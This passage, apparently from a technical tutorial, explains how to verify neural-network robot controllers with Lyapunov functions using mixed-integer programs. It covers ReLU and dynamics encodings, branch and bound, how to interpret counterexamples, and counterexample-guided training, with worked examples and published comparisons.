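Wu and colleagues use a much simpler scheme. They take the largest absolute value M that interval arithmetic produces for any layer and set L = −M and U = M for every neuron. These bounds are sound, but because they are symmetric about zero, they can never determine the sign of a neuron's input. They can also make the relaxation much looser. If M is 50, a neuron whose input lies between −1 and 1 has a relaxed output of up to 25 at y = 0, compared with 0.5 under its own bounds. The solver's preprocessing may tighten the relaxation somewhat.

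### Three ways to encode the dynamics

The remaining constraint in the program is x⁺ = f(x, u). If the system is linear, x⁺ = Ax + Bu is already a linear constraint. Otherwise there are three options, which differ in what a successful check proves.

#### Piecewise-affine systems

Some systems follow one of several linear laws depending on where the state is. A robot foot, for instance, can obey one law in the air and another while it presses on a springy floor. In mode i, the next state is A_i x + B_i u + c_i, and the mode applies where F_i x ≤ h_i. Chen and colleagues give each mode a binary variable μ_i and its own copies x_i and u_i of the state and input, with

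F_i x_i ≤ μ_i h_i and G u_i ≤ μ_i g for every mode i,

Σ μ_i = 1, x = Σ x_i, u = Σ u_i,

x⁺ = Σ (A_i x_i + B_i u_i + μ_i c_i).

Exactly one μ_i equals 1, and the others equal 0. For example, if a mode of a one-dimensional system applies for x between 1 and 3, its constraint is μ_i ≤ x_i ≤ 3μ_i, so μ_i = 0 forces x_i = 0. The same holds in any number of dimensions, provided that each mode's region is bounded. All terms of the inactive modes therefore vanish from the sums, leaving the law of the active mode.

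The constraint Gu ≤ g describes a bounded set of control inputs that must contain every output of the controller over the search region. If the set were too small, the solver would skip states, as it does when a ReLU bound is too tight. Chen and colleagues compute the set with interval arithmetic.

The encoding is exact for the system itself. A system with N modes, n state variables and m inputs needs N binary variables and N(n + m) additional continuous variables.

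#### A network fitted to the dynamics

Most robots are not piecewise affine, since their equations contain sines, cosines and products. Dai and colleagues simulate many pairs of states and inputs, fit a leaky ReLU network ψ to the results by regression, and define

x⁺ = ψ(x, u) − ψ(x*, u*) + x*.

The two constants ensure that the real machine's equilibrium is also an exact equilibrium of the model, which would almost certainly not be true with a fitted network alone. Because the dynamics model is also a network, it can be encoded in the same way as the other networks.

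The check is exact only for the fitted network, so the quality of the fit matters. The mean squared error is around 10⁻⁶ for the pendulum and the planar quadrotor, whose networks have 10 and 14 neurons respectively. For the 3D quadrotor it is around 10⁻⁴ with 20 neurons, and Dai and colleagues report that a more accurate network would have been too large for their solver. Wu and colleagues object that real systems rarely have dynamics given by a neural network.

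#### Bounds on the true dynamics

Wu and colleagues keep the true equations and enclose them. They divide the search region into cells, find linear functions below and above f in each cell, and replace x⁺ = f(x, u) by

f_low(x) ≤ x⁺ ≤ f_high(x).

If the solver finds no violation in any cell, the condition holds for the true dynamics.

The bounds can come from a Lipschitz constant λ, which limits how fast f changes. Starting from the value of f at the lowest corner of the cell, the upper bound rises and the lower bound falls at rate λ along every axis. These bounds work for any Lipschitz continuous system, but they are loose. Where f is convex or concave in a variable, a tangent and a chord give much tighter bounds. On the cell from θ = 0.5 to θ = 1, the sine curve lies above its chord and below its tangent at the midpoint, and these two lines are at most 0.023 apart. The Lipschitz bounds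 with λ = 1 are 1.0 apart at θ = 1. Splitting the cell in half cuts the largest gap between tangent and chord to about a quarter, or at most 0.006.

Evaluating f at the reported state shows whether a violation is real or only reflects slack in the bounds. If it is real, the state is a counterexample. Otherwise, Wu and colleagues split the cell and compute tighter bounds in each part, so small cells appear only where the enclosure was too loose. For the cart-pole, they start by dividing the ranges of the pole's angle and angular velocity, both −1 to 1, into intervals of 0.1, or 0.05 near the equilibrium. This makes roughly 400 cells, each with its own program. The cart's position and velocity need no division because they don't occur in the nonlinear terms.

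This verifier is sound but not exact on a fixed set of cells. Splitting the cells further shrinks the slack towards zero, so if every state outside the excluded ball satisfies the condition by some margin, the verifier will eventually prove that the condition holds there.

| Dynamics | What the program gains | What the check settles |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise affine | one binary variable and one copy of state and input per mode | exact for the system itself |
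| Fitted ReLU network | up to one binary variable per neuron | exact for the fitted network |
| Linear bounds | no binary variables, but one program per cell | sound for the true equations, not exact |

### Stronger encodings than big-M

The big-M relaxation is as tight as possible for a single ReLU treated as a function of y alone. But y is a weighted sum of several inputs, and the relaxation does not account for their individual values, so it can be looser than necessary. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a neuron that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so y has bounds L = −1.5 and U = 0.5. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the neuron outputs 0, but the big-M constraints with β = ½ allow an output of 0.25.

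The additional constraint w ≤ 0.5x₂ removes this false value. It holds for every true output because w is at most max(0, x₂ − 0.5), which never exceeds 0.5x₂ when x₂ lies between 0 and 1. The big-M encoding cannot express such a constraint because it links w only to the sum.

The gap grows with the number of inputs. Anderson and colleagues consider a neuron that adds up n inputs, where n is even and each input is between −γ and γ. When half of the inputs are γ and half are −γ, the sum and the true output are zero, but the relaxation allows an output of nγ/2. For ten inputs between −1 and 1, that is 5.

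One remedy is to give each neuron separate copies of its inputs for the on and off modes, as in the encoding of piecewise-affine dynamics. This produces the tightest possible relaxation of a single neuron, but every neuron needs a copy of the whole previous layer. For the 3D quadrotor's Lyapunov network, with 12 inputs and layers of 16, 12 and 8 neurons, the formulas of Anderson and colleagues give 528 continuous variables instead of 48. Anderson and colleagues add that such formulations tend to perform worse in practice than their tightness suggests.

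Their own formulation is just as tight but doesn't need the copies. It consists of constraints like w ≤ 0.5x₂, whose number grows exponentially with the number of inputs to the neuron, but the solver can add them as needed. It solves the relaxation, searches for a constraint that the solution violates, adds it and repeats. Each search takes time proportional to the number of inputs. On verification problems for classifiers of handwritten digits, a few rounds of this reduced solution times by orders of magnitude.

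*Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues, 2021) splits a neuron's inputs into groups and copies only the weighted sum of each group. The resulting relaxation ranges from the big-M relaxation, with a single group, to the tightest relaxation of the neuron, with one group per input. Splitting 16 inputs into four groups, for example, requires copies of four sums instead of 16 inputs. In the paper's experiments, such intermediate formulations outperformed the existing ones.

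Both results are about single neurons, and combining the tightest relaxation of every neuron does not give the tightest relaxation of the network. Dai and colleagues used plain big-M constraints and named both stronger formulations as future work. The first layers of their pendulum networks have only two or three inputs per neuron, few enough to write out every additional constraint from the start. Some neurons in the 3D quadrotor's networks have 16 inputs, and for those the solver would have to generate the constraints as needed.

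## Solving the program and reading a counterexample

Mixed-integer solvers find the largest violation by branch and bound, which narrows the gap between a lower and an upper bound on the maximum. Any state in the box gives a lower bound, because the maximum is at least as large as the violation produced by one step of the closed loop from that state. The relaxation in which each binary variable can take any value between 0 and 1 gives an upper bound. For a MILP, this relaxation is a linear program, which is quick to solve.

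If the two bounds differ, the solver splits the problem:

1. It picks an undecided neuron and creates two subproblems, one with the neuron on and one with it off.
2. It solves the relaxation of each subproblem.
3. It discards a subproblem if no state satisfies the constraints, or if the upper bound is no higher than the largest violation found so far.
4. It repeats these steps on the remaining subproblems until the highest remaining upper bound meets the largest violation found.

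Fixing a neuron's mode removes the slack in that neuron's relaxation, so the bounds usually tighten with each split. Once every neuron's mode is fixed, the relaxation is exact, so the search finishes if it has enough time. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also states that, for bounding methods in general, splitting turns an incomplete verifier into a complete one.

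*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) shows that many verifiers, including some built on SMT solvers, use branch and bound. They differ in how they choose the next subproblem, split it and bound it. Bunel and colleagues combined the better choices from earlier methods and made verification almost a hundred times faster in some cases.

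The bounds on the neurons' inputs strongly affect the size of the search. In one experiment on a digit classifier, Tjeng and colleagues computed these bounds over the small permitted changes to each image, and the solver explored 1.9 subproblems per image on average. When they computed the bounds over all possible images instead, the average rose to 650, and the mean solving time rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds.

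With a quadratic Lyapunov function, the relaxation itself is hard to solve because the problem stays nonconvex even without the binary variables. Chen and colleagues use the commercial solver Gurobi, which rewrites the objective in terms of products of two variables and also splits the ranges of continuous variables.

### When the search can stop

A run can end in three ways:

- **Counterexample.** The solver has found a state with a positive violation.
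- **Proof.** The upper bound has fallen to zero, within the solver's tolerance. If the program leaves out a ball around the equilibrium, the upper bound has to fall below zero.
- **Time-out.** The solver has found no positive violation, but the upper bound is still positive when the time runs out.

Verification depends only on the sign of the maximum violation, so the solver can often stop before it finds the maximum. Bunel and colleagues describe this shortcut for a minimisation problem. To apply it when maximising the violation, the solver sets its initial best value to zero. It can then discard every subproblem whose upper bound is not positive, and it stops at the first state with a positive violation.

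Wu and colleagues drop the objective and ask the solver for any state outside the excluded ball at which V fails to fall by the required amount. Any such state is a counterexample, provided that the dynamics in the program are exact. If the constraints have no solution, the condition holds. Dai and colleagues run the search until it reaches the maximum because they want the worst counterexample. The solver often finds other counterexamples along the way, which are useful for retraining the networks.

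There is less room to stop the solver early when the goal is a proof. The violation at the equilibrium is exactly zero, so if the box includes the equilibrium, the upper bound has to become tight there. Excluding a ball around the equilibrium creates some slack, though often very little. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the largest remaining violation was about −7 × 10⁻⁷, at a state on the edge of the excluded region. Its magnitude is small because the state is so close to the equilibrium. V is only about 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ there, so it falls by 1.3%.

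Chen and colleagues handle the excluded region separately. They make it small enough that the closed loop is linear inside it, so the equilibrium is asymptotically stable exactly when every eigenvalue of the closed-loop matrix has magnitude below 1. In this example, both eigenvalues have magnitude 0.54.

A time-out does not show whether the controller is stable, but published comparisons can fail to distinguish time-outs from counterexamples. Wu and colleagues record a region of attraction of zero whenever verification fails. On the cart-pole, some of the competing methods failed because a counterexample existed and others because verification exceeded the two-hour limit.

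### A controller that is too weak for its box

Take the one-dimensional system x⁺ = 1.2x + u, whose state grows by 20% per step without control. A network with two ReLUs supplies the input:

h₁ = max(0, x + 0.15),

h₂ = max(0, 0.3 − h₁),

u = h₂ − 0.15.

The network outputs −x for x between −0.15 and 0.15, −0.15 for larger x, and 0.15 for smaller x. Let the candidate Lyapunov function be V(x) = |x|, the box be −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and the margin ε be zero for now.

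Interval arithmetic puts the input of the first ReLU between −0.85 and 1.15 and the input of the second between −0.85 and 0.3. The big-M constraints are therefore

h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ x + 0.15, h₁ ≤ 1.15β₁, h₁ ≤ x + 0.15 + 0.85(1 − β₁),

h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ 0.3 − h₁, h₂ ≤ 0.3β₂, h₂ ≤ 0.3 − h₁ + 0.85(1 − β₂),

x⁺ = 1.2x + h₂ − 0.15, −1 ≤ x ≤ 1,

with β₁ and β₂ binary.

The violation is |x⁺| − |x|. The |x| term needs no binary variable. A new variable t with t ≥ x and t ≥ −x can replace it, because t has a minus sign in the objective and maximisation pushes it down to exactly |x|. The same substitution would remove 12 of the 148 binary variables counted earlier for the 3D quadrotor. The substitution doesn't work for |x⁺|, which has a plus sign. But |x⁺| is the larger of x⁺ and −x⁺, so it is enough to solve two programs, one maximising x⁺ − t and the other −x⁺ − t.

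The table lists the upper bound from each relaxation, the state at which the relaxation attains it, and the true violation at that state.

| Program | Subproblem | Upper bound | State | True violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x⁺ − t | no split | 0.111 | 0 | 0 |
| | h₂ on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | h₂ off | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| −x⁺ − t | no split | 0.246 | −0.478 | −0.054 |
| | h₁ on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | h₁ off | 0.05 | −1 | 0.05 |

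Before any split, the relaxations of both programs are inconclusive. In the first, the relaxation attains its maximum at x = 0, where h₁ = 0.15. The true h₂ is also 0.15, but the relaxation allows h₂ to reach 0.261, and the excess of 0.111 becomes the bound. In the second, the relaxed solution has h₁ = 0.3 at x = −0.478, although the true value is 0. This makes h₂ zero and the next state −0.724, instead of the true −0.424.

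Each program needs only one split. With h₂ off, the first program's relaxation has a maximum of 0.05 at x = 1, and the closed loop moves from 1 to 1.05, so the upper and lower bounds agree. The solver discards the subproblem with h₂ on because its upper bound is zero. The second program is solved the same way with h₁, and its maximum is 0.05 at x = −1.

How much a split tightens the bound depends on which neuron is split. Splitting the first program on h₁ would have left the bound at 0.111, because all the slack comes from h₂. Splitting the second on h₂ would have left it at 0.246 unless the solver also recomputed the neuron bounds. The starting bound depends on the relaxation. According to Bunel and colleagues, the SMT-based verifier Reluplex uses only the constraints that a ReLU's output is at least zero, at least its input and at most U. With that relaxation, both programs would start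 from an upper bound of 0.35.

Splitting the box at x = 0 and recomputing the neuron bounds in each half would settle both programs without splitting on any neuron. On the right half, h₁ is always on and the tighter bounds on h₂ bring the first program's upper bound to exactly 0.05. On the left half, h₂ is always on and the second program's upper bound is 0.05. Bunel and colleagues found that splitting the inputs works very well for small problems with few inputs, but often poorly for large networks, which have many more neurons than inputs. They split on neurons for those networks, as *Fast and Complete* (2020) also does.

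The counterexample at x = 1 is a real failure of the closed loop, because the state moves away from the origin, from 1 to 1.05, 1.11 and 1.18. For any x above 0.15, the closed loop is x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.15. This has a second equilibrium at 0.75, and the state's distance from it grows by 20% per step. The region of attraction is therefore the open interval from −0.75 to 0.75, and no Lyapunov function could have passed the check on the whole box.

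On the smaller box |x| ≤ 0.7, the check passes even with a positive margin. The decrease condition is tightest at the edge, where the state moves from 0.7 to 0.69 and V falls by 1/70 of its value, so the condition holds for any ε up to about 0.014. With ε = 0.014, the two relaxations start with upper bounds of 0.097 and 0.194, and the same two splits reduce both bounds to zero.

If the solver had timed out before those splits, the result would have been of little use. A violation of at most δ keeps V below about δ/ε in the long run, provided that the trajectory stays in the box. With δ = 0.194 and ε = 0.014, that limit is about 14, which is 20 times the highest value of V in the box.

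The example also shows why the margin ε has to be positive. With ε = 0 on the box |x| ≤ 0.75, the largest violation is zero, so the controller appears to pass even though a state at 0.75 never moves.

### A counterexample that refutes only the candidate

A failed check can also come from a poor choice of V. Consider a system with two states and no input left to choose:

x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂,

x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂.

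A counterexample rules out the candidate Lyapunov function, but the system may still be stable. For example, the linear system that maps (x₁, x₂) to (0.5x₁ + 2x₂, 0.5x₂) is stable, because both eigenvalues of its matrix are 0.5 and every trajectory therefore converges to the origin. Suppose the candidate is V(x) = |x₁| + |x₂|, and the solver searches the box where both states lie between −1 and 1 for the point where V increases most in one step. It returns (0, 1). The next state is (2, 0.5), so V rises from 1 to 2.5, and this V is not a Lyapunov function for the system.

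V is above its starting value for four steps:

| Step | State | \|x₁\| + \|x₂\| | \|x₁\| + 8\|x₂\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | (2, 0.5) | 2.5 | 6 |
| 2 | (2, 0.25) | 2.25 | 4 |
| 3 | (1.5, 0.125) | 1.625 | 2.5 |
| 4 | (1, 0.0625) | 1.0625 | 1.5 |
| 5 | (0.625, 0.03125) | 0.656 | 0.875 |

The second state variable feeds strongly into the first, so x₁ grows for a while before both die out. The function |x₁| + 8|x₂| allows for this by giving x₂ more weight. After one step its value is at most

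0.5|x₁| + 2|x₂| + 8 × 0.5|x₂| = 0.5|x₁| + 6|x₂|,

which is no more than three quarters of |x₁| + 8|x₂|. It therefore falls by at least a quarter at every step, from every state.

The counterexample also shows how to change the candidate. With a weight c on |x₂|, one step from (0, 1) changes V from c to 2 + 0.5c. V decreases only if c is above 4, so this one state rules out every weight up to 4. Every larger weight works.

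Chen and colleagues ran into the same problem with a neural network controller. They trained a ReLU network with 30 neurons to imitate a model predictive controller for a two-state linear system, then tried to verify the network over the predictive controller's region of attraction. The best quadratic candidate passed only after they shrank this region to 89% of its width in every direction, or 79% of its area. They then tried a piecewise quadratic candidate, a quadratic function of the current and next states together, which passed on the full region.

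Both cases used the same network, so the counterexamples outside the smaller region were due to the quadratic candidates. The better candidate took 51 seconds of total solver time, compared with 10. Its decrease condition covers two steps of the closed loop, so the program contains two copies of the controller and the dynamics.

When Dai and colleagues simulated their 3D quadrotor, V always fell with the fitted network but sometimes rose with the original equations of motion. The quadrotor still reached its goal in every simulation. The states where V rose are counterexamples to V as a Lyapunov function for the original equations, but they don't show that the controller fails.

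### False alarms

If the program encloses the dynamics between linear bounds, a reported violation may be a false alarm, because the solver can choose a next state that the machine would never reach.

Suppose the term 1.2x in the one-dimensional example stood for a nonlinear function and the program constrained its value only to within 0.02. On the box |x| ≤ 0.7, with ε = 0, the solver could report x = 0.7 with a next state of 0.71, so V would seem to rise by 0.01. Evaluating the true dynamics at x = 0.7 gives 0.69, so V actually falls by 0.01.

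Tighter bounds remove this false alarm. If the bounds are within 0.005, the highest next state from 0.7 is 0.695, and V falls for every value they allow. Tighter bounds cannot remove a real counterexample, so Wu and colleagues split a cell only after a false alarm.

Near the equilibrium, tighter bounds shrink the ball that has to be excluded but do not eliminate it. In this example, the closed loop multiplies a small state by 0.2, so an error of 0.005 can produce an apparent rise wherever |x| is below 0.00625.

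### Finding the cause

An engineer who has a counterexample needs to know what to change. The tests below go from the quickest to the most demanding.

A counterexample can be checked by taking only the state x from the solver's answer and computing the input, the next state and both values of V with the same code that runs the controller. If the results differ from the solver's values even though both use the same model of the dynamics, the problem is in the encoding. The constraints may contain a mistake, or the bounds may be too wide for the solver's tolerance. Solvers accept a binary variable that is within a small tolerance of 0 or 1. If that tolerance is 10⁻⁵ and a neuron's upper bound U is 1000, the constraint w ≤ Uβ allows an output of 0.01 from a neuron that should be off.

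This test can't detect bounds that are too narrow, because such bounds exclude counterexamples instead of creating them. To look for these errors, an engineer can fix x in the program at many random states and check that the solver finds a solution each time, with the same next state as the ordinary code.

**2. The next step is to compute the next state from the true equations.** If V then falls by the required amount, the counterexample is a false alarm. The remedy is to split the cell or, if a fitted network represents the dynamics, to fit that network more accurately. If V doesn't fall by that amount, the counterexample is real.

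If a trajectory simulated forward from the counterexample converges, the controller works from that state, and the candidate Lyapunov function is the likely cause. The margin can also be too strict. In the one-dimensional example with ε = 0.02, the state 0.7 is a counterexample because V would have to fall to 0.686 but falls only to 0.69. The trajectory still converges, and the check passes with a smaller margin.

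A finite simulation can prove convergence if it ends in a certified region of attraction. In the same example, the state 0.72 lies outside the verified box, but it moves to 0.714, 0.707 and then 0.698, which is inside the certified interval.

**4. Could any permitted inputs bring the state to the equilibrium?** This question applies when the trajectory does not converge. In the one-dimensional example, the answer for x = 1 depends on the actuator. If the actuator can deliver more than 0.2, an input below −0.2 moves the state towards zero, so the failure comes from the controller. If 0.15 is the actuator's own limit, no controller can bring the state to zero, and the box has to shrink.

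For a robot, the engineer can search for a sequence of inputs within the actuator limits that moves it from the counterexample state to the equilibrium. With piecewise-linear dynamics, this search is another mixed-integer program, which covers several steps. If the program has a solution, the state is recoverable. Otherwise, the robot can't recover within that number of steps, but it might with more.

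A second controller can also show that the goal is reachable from a state where the first one fails. Dai and colleagues simulated a planar quadrotor from 10,000 random starting states, once with their neural network controller and once with an LQR controller, under the same thrust limits. The LQR controller failed from 1,922 states, and the neural network controller succeeded from all but four of these. The goal was therefore reachable from the other 1,918, where the LQR controller failed because it commanded more thrust than the rotors could produce.

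For some systems, no network of this kind can pass verification. Dai and colleagues point out that their method works only if a sufficiently regular controller, such as a locally Lipschitz one, can stabilise the system, which rules out the unicycle. Shrinking the box around the equilibrium or trying a different candidate won't help with such a system, and the engineer needs another type of controller.

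## Repairing the controller and the Lyapunov function with counterexamples

Counterexamples can also drive the repair automatically, in a loop between a learner and a verifier. The learner proposes a candidate Lyapunov function and, in most methods, a controller as well. The verifier then solves the mixed-integer programs of the previous sections. If it finds a counterexample, the learner must make a new proposal that also works at that state, and the loop repeats until the verifier finds none, which completes the proof. A crude learner doesn't weaken the proof, because the proof depends only on the verifier's check, but the loop may then need many calls to the solver or never finish.

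### Searching for V under a fixed controller

Chen and colleagues leave the controller alone and search for a quadratic V(x) = xᵀPx. At a given state x, the change in V over one step is

x⁺ᵀPx⁺ − xᵀPx.

For a given state, the condition that V falls is linear in the entries of P, however complicated the controller is. Each state therefore defines a flat boundary in the space of possible matrices, and V falls at that state only for matrices on one side of it. A counterexample rules out the current P and every other matrix on the same side of its boundary. Multiplying V by a positive constant doesn't change whether it falls, so P can be limited to matrices between zero and the identity I.

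The learner proposes the analytic centre of what remains, the P that minimises

−Σ log(xᵀPx − x⁺ᵀPx⁺) − log det P − log det(I − P),

where the sum runs over the counterexamples so far. Each term grows without limit as P approaches one of the boundaries, so the minimum lies well inside all of them. Before the first counterexample, the centre is ½I.

This example uses the previous section's stable linear system, which moves (x₁, x₂) to (0.5x₁ + 2x₂, 0.5x₂), and candidates of the form V = px₁² + qx₂² with p and q between 0 and 1. The first proposal is p = q = ½. On the box from −1 to 1 in both variables, the worst counterexample is (1, 1), which moves to (2.5, 0.5) and raises V from 1 to 3.25. For V to fall there, 6.25p + 0.25q must be less than p + q, so q must be greater than 7p. V falls at every state exactly when q > 64p/9, or about 7.11p, so this one counterexample rules out nearly all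 the bad candidates. The centre of the remaining candidates is close to p = 0.05 and q = 0.75, and it passes.

If the learner chooses the centre of the remaining set, every counterexample removes a substantial part of that set. The loop then ends after at most a constant times n³/r² verifier calls, where n is the number of states and r is the radius of a ball contained in the set of valid matrices. A learner that accepted any pair not yet ruled out could try q = 7.05p, which fails, then keep trying pairs just short of the limit and never finish.

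There is no such bound when no valid P exists. The loop may go on indefinitely, or it may end because the counterexamples rule out every candidate P, which proves that no quadratic V works for that controller on that region.

The loops were short in both of Chen and colleagues' examples. For the two-state linear system of the previous section, the quadratic search took 10 rounds and the piecewise quadratic search took 5. The other example was a pendulum balancing next to an elastic wall, a piecewise-affine system with two modes. Its controller had 40 neurons and imitated a model predictive controller. A quadratic V passed after 10 rounds and 9.9 seconds of solver time, on a region scaled to 81% of the intended width. A piecewise quadratic V passed on the full region after 9 rounds and 124 seconds. These figures cover only the final run. Chen and colleagues found the largest workable scale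 by bisection, so they also had to run the loop at scales that were too large, where it is not guaranteed to end.

### When V is a network

The guarantee requires V to be linear in its parameters, which rules out most piecewise-linear candidates. Suppose V(x) is the largest of m linear functions of x. V decreases in a step from x to x⁺ if at least one of the m functions is larger at x than all of them are at x⁺. Each of the m functions gives a convex set of candidates for which it meets this condition, so the candidates that work at a single state form a union of convex sets, which has no centre in the sense used above.

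Berger and Sankaranarayanan (2022), in *Learning fixed-complexity polyhedral Lyapunov functions from counterexamples*, study this type of function for hybrid linear systems, which switch between linear laws. They prove that deciding whether a valid V with m pieces exists is NP-hard. Their first counterexample loop can run forever, so they add a cutting-plane argument to obtain a version that always ends.

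For neural networks, the learner is usually gradient descent, which can get stuck even when good weights exist. When a loop fails, it is therefore hard to tell whether the cause is the training, the size of the network or the system itself. Such loops can still work well on small problems. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) describes a two-state example on a disc of radius 100 in which the loop succeeded in its third round, after two counterexamples.

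### Training on a list or on the worst case

In 2020, Dai and colleagues trained a network V for piecewise-linear systems by using its largest violation as the training loss. Earlier optimisation methods needed an engineer to divide the state space into pieces beforehand, but in this method the network's ReLUs determine the division during training. A year later, Dai and colleagues extended the method to train the controller as well, and compared it with the more common approach of collecting counterexamples in a list.

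The list method keeps one training set for the positivity condition and one for the decrease condition:

1. Solve both mixed-integer programs.
2. Add every counterexample to the matching training set, including those that the solver came across on its way to the worst one.
3. Adjust the weights of V and the controller by gradient descent until the violations on both sets are zero, or until a limit on the number of passes.
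4. Return to step 1, and stop when neither program has a positive maximum.

The worst-case method, which has no training set, solves both programs and computes how their maxima depend on the weights. It then changes the weights by one small step to reduce the maxima and solves the programs again.

The gradient of a maximum found by a solver may seem hard to compute, but most of the program drops out at the solution. The binary variables have settled, and only the constraints that hold with equality matter. What remains is a system of linear equations As = b for the continuous variables s, so the largest violation is

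γ = cᵀA⁻¹b + d,

where A, b, c and d all depend on the weights θ. Standard software can differentiate this formula. The gradient is undefined if a tiny change in the weights would switch a neuron's mode or change which constraints are tight.

The weak controller from the previous section, for x⁺ = 1.2x + u, shows how the two methods differ. Write its constants as c₁ = 0.15 and c₂ = 0.3, so that

h₁ = max(0, x + c₁),

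h₂ = max(0, c₂ − h₁),

u = h₂ − (c₂ − c₁).

The input can range from −(c₂ − c₁) to c₁. With V = |x| on the box [−1, 1], the violation is 0.2 − (c₂ − c₁) at x = 1 and 0.2 − c₁ at x = −1, both equal to 0.05.

Suppose the solver returns x = 1. To reduce that violation, the worst-case method raises c₂ and lowers c₁ by equal amounts. A step of 0.03 lowers the violation at x = 1 to −0.01 but raises the one at x = −1 to 0.08, so the next step has to undo part of the first. At this step size, the method needs ten steps to reach c₁ = 0.21 and c₂ = 0.42, where both violations are −0.01, and each step requires the solver. The list method, with both states in its training set, evaluates only those two states for each adjustment, then calls the solver once to confirm the result.

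That advantage depends on a few states being enough to represent the whole box. Dai and colleagues' average times suggest that it disappears as the number of states grows:

| System | States | List method | Worst-case method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 s | 224 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 948 s | 1,005 s |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | no result after 5 days | 65.7 hours |

Dai and colleagues suspect that the list method overfits, because gradient descent removes the violations at the listed states but creates large ones elsewhere. The planar quadrotor results fit this explanation, since the list method's loss fluctuated wildly while the worst-case method's loss fell steadily. However, they call the comparison "not yet conclusive" and were still working on the list method for large tasks.

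Each average is meant to cover ten runs, but the one for the 3D quadrotor covers only three because the runs took so long. On the planar quadrotor, two runs of the list method timed out after six hours, and its average leaves them out. Counting them at six hours each would raise it from 948 to about 5,080 seconds, five times the figure for the worst-case method. The worst-case method therefore did better on this system, at least in reliability, even though the averages in the middle row are close.

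The boxes in this comparison were small. To handle larger ones, Dai and colleagues enlarged the box in stages, starting each stage with the networks from the previous one. The first pendulum box covered angles up to 36° on either side of upright and speeds up to 1 radian per second, and both methods finished it within a few minutes. The final box covered a full turn and speeds up to 5 radians per second, and took up to three hours. For the planar quadrotor, the time rose from 20 minutes to a day.

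### Testing the result against LQR

In the 10,000 planar quadrotor simulations mentioned in the previous section, the network succeeded from 9,996 starting states and the LQR controller from 8,078. The network succeeded from every starting state where the LQR controller did.

The network was trained with the thrust limits built in, while the LQR design ignored them, and many of the LQR failures disappeared when Dai and colleagues raised the limits. The result therefore shows the value of accounting for the limits, and a controller that did so by other means would have been a stronger baseline. The starting states also came from a box somewhat larger than the verified one, so the proof does not cover all of them. On two further slices of the state space, with speeds up to twice the verified limit, the network failed only from starting states outside the verified box.

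### Gradient search first, the solver last

In both of Dai and colleagues' methods, the solver finds every counterexample, although most counterexamples early in training are easy to find. Wu and colleagues find these with a gradient search and call the solver only when the search finds few more. They start from a batch of random states and move every state variable by a fixed step in the direction that increases the violation. If a state leaves the box, they move it back to the edge. After a number of steps, they keep the states that fail a condition or that pass the decrease condition only narrowly.

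Each update of the weights uses three groups of states:

- new counterexamples from the gradient search,
- a random sample from a buffer, which starts with states from all over the box and also stores past finds of the search,
- every counterexample that the solver has ever returned.

Training on the whole buffer each time would get slower as the buffer grows. The broad sample also helps prevent overfitting by keeping V and the controller from distorting in parts of the box where no counterexample has turned up lately. After a fixed number of updates, the solver checks the conditions cell by cell. If some cells fail, it rechecks only those until they pass, then checks every cell again.

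The controller starts as an LQR solution for the linearised system or a policy from reinforcement learning. At first, training updates only V and keeps this controller fixed.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on four systems with ten random seeds. They compared it with LQR, sum-of-squares programming (which searches for a polynomial V), and two earlier neural methods, neural Lyapunov control (NLC) and a variant for unknown dynamics (UNL). The table gives averages for the two smaller systems, the pendulum and a car that follows a circular path, with failed runs counted as zero area.

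| Method | Pendulum: time | Area | Success | Path: time | Area | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | under 1 s | 14 | yes | under 1 s | 1.0 | yes |
| Sum of squares | under 1 s | 6 | yes | under 1 s | 1.8 | yes |
| NLC | 519 s | 13 | 20% | 151 s | 1.4 | 80% |
| UNL | 821 s | 1 | 30% | 925 s | 0.1 | 10% |
| Wu, LQR start | 8.1 s | 61 | 100% | 9.8 s | 8 | 100% |
| Wu, learned start | not tested | not tested | not tested | 14 s | 9 | 100% |

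The certified areas are several times those of any baseline. The time advantage is less uniform than it appears in the table, because the 14 seconds exclude about 155 seconds of reinforcement learning. With that time included, the learned start is no faster than NLC on the path-following car. It also gains little area over the LQR start. The neural baselines were also at a disadvantage because they were built for continuous time and use linear controllers. Without a torque limit, NLC succeeded on the pendulum in every run, taking 28 seconds on average.

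The other two systems were the cart-pole and a planar drone with two thrusters, which has six states. Wu and colleagues' method succeeded in every run, taking an average of 0.9 hours for the cart-pole and 13 hours for the drone. No baseline produced a certificate within the time limits of 2 hours for the cart-pole and 24 hours for the drone. These failures are partly due to the baselines' verifier, an SMT solver called dReal. With the LQR controller for the cart-pole, dReal found a counterexample in a box reaching to 0.16 in each variable, but returned no result within two hours for a box reaching to 0.15.

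Wu and colleagues then removed parts of their method to see which ones mattered. Without the gradient search, the mixed-integer solver had to find all the counterexamples. A pendulum run then took over 300 seconds, the success rate fell to 80% and the average area fell to 42. They describe this as two orders of magnitude slower, though 300 seconds is about 37 times the full method's 8.1 seconds. The effect was worse for the path-following car, whose runs took over 550 seconds and succeeded only 10% of the time.

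Replacing the mixed-integer solver with dReal made little difference on the pendulum, where the runs took 6.0 seconds and certified an average area of 57. On the car, 60% of the runs succeeded from the LQR start and none from the learned one. On the cart-pole and the drone, no runs finished in time. The choice of solver is therefore decisive for the harder problems, while the gradient search already helps on the easiest one.

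### Comparing six forms of V

Ledesma Martin and Pauli use nearly the same procedure to study how much the form of V matters. They report that training a controller and V together from random weights often fails, even if V is positive by construction, because a random controller may make the closed loop unstable. They therefore first train the controller to imitate an LQR controller for 1,000 passes, then train V alone for 500 passes. Each round of joint training lasts 500 passes, after which the solver checks the result.

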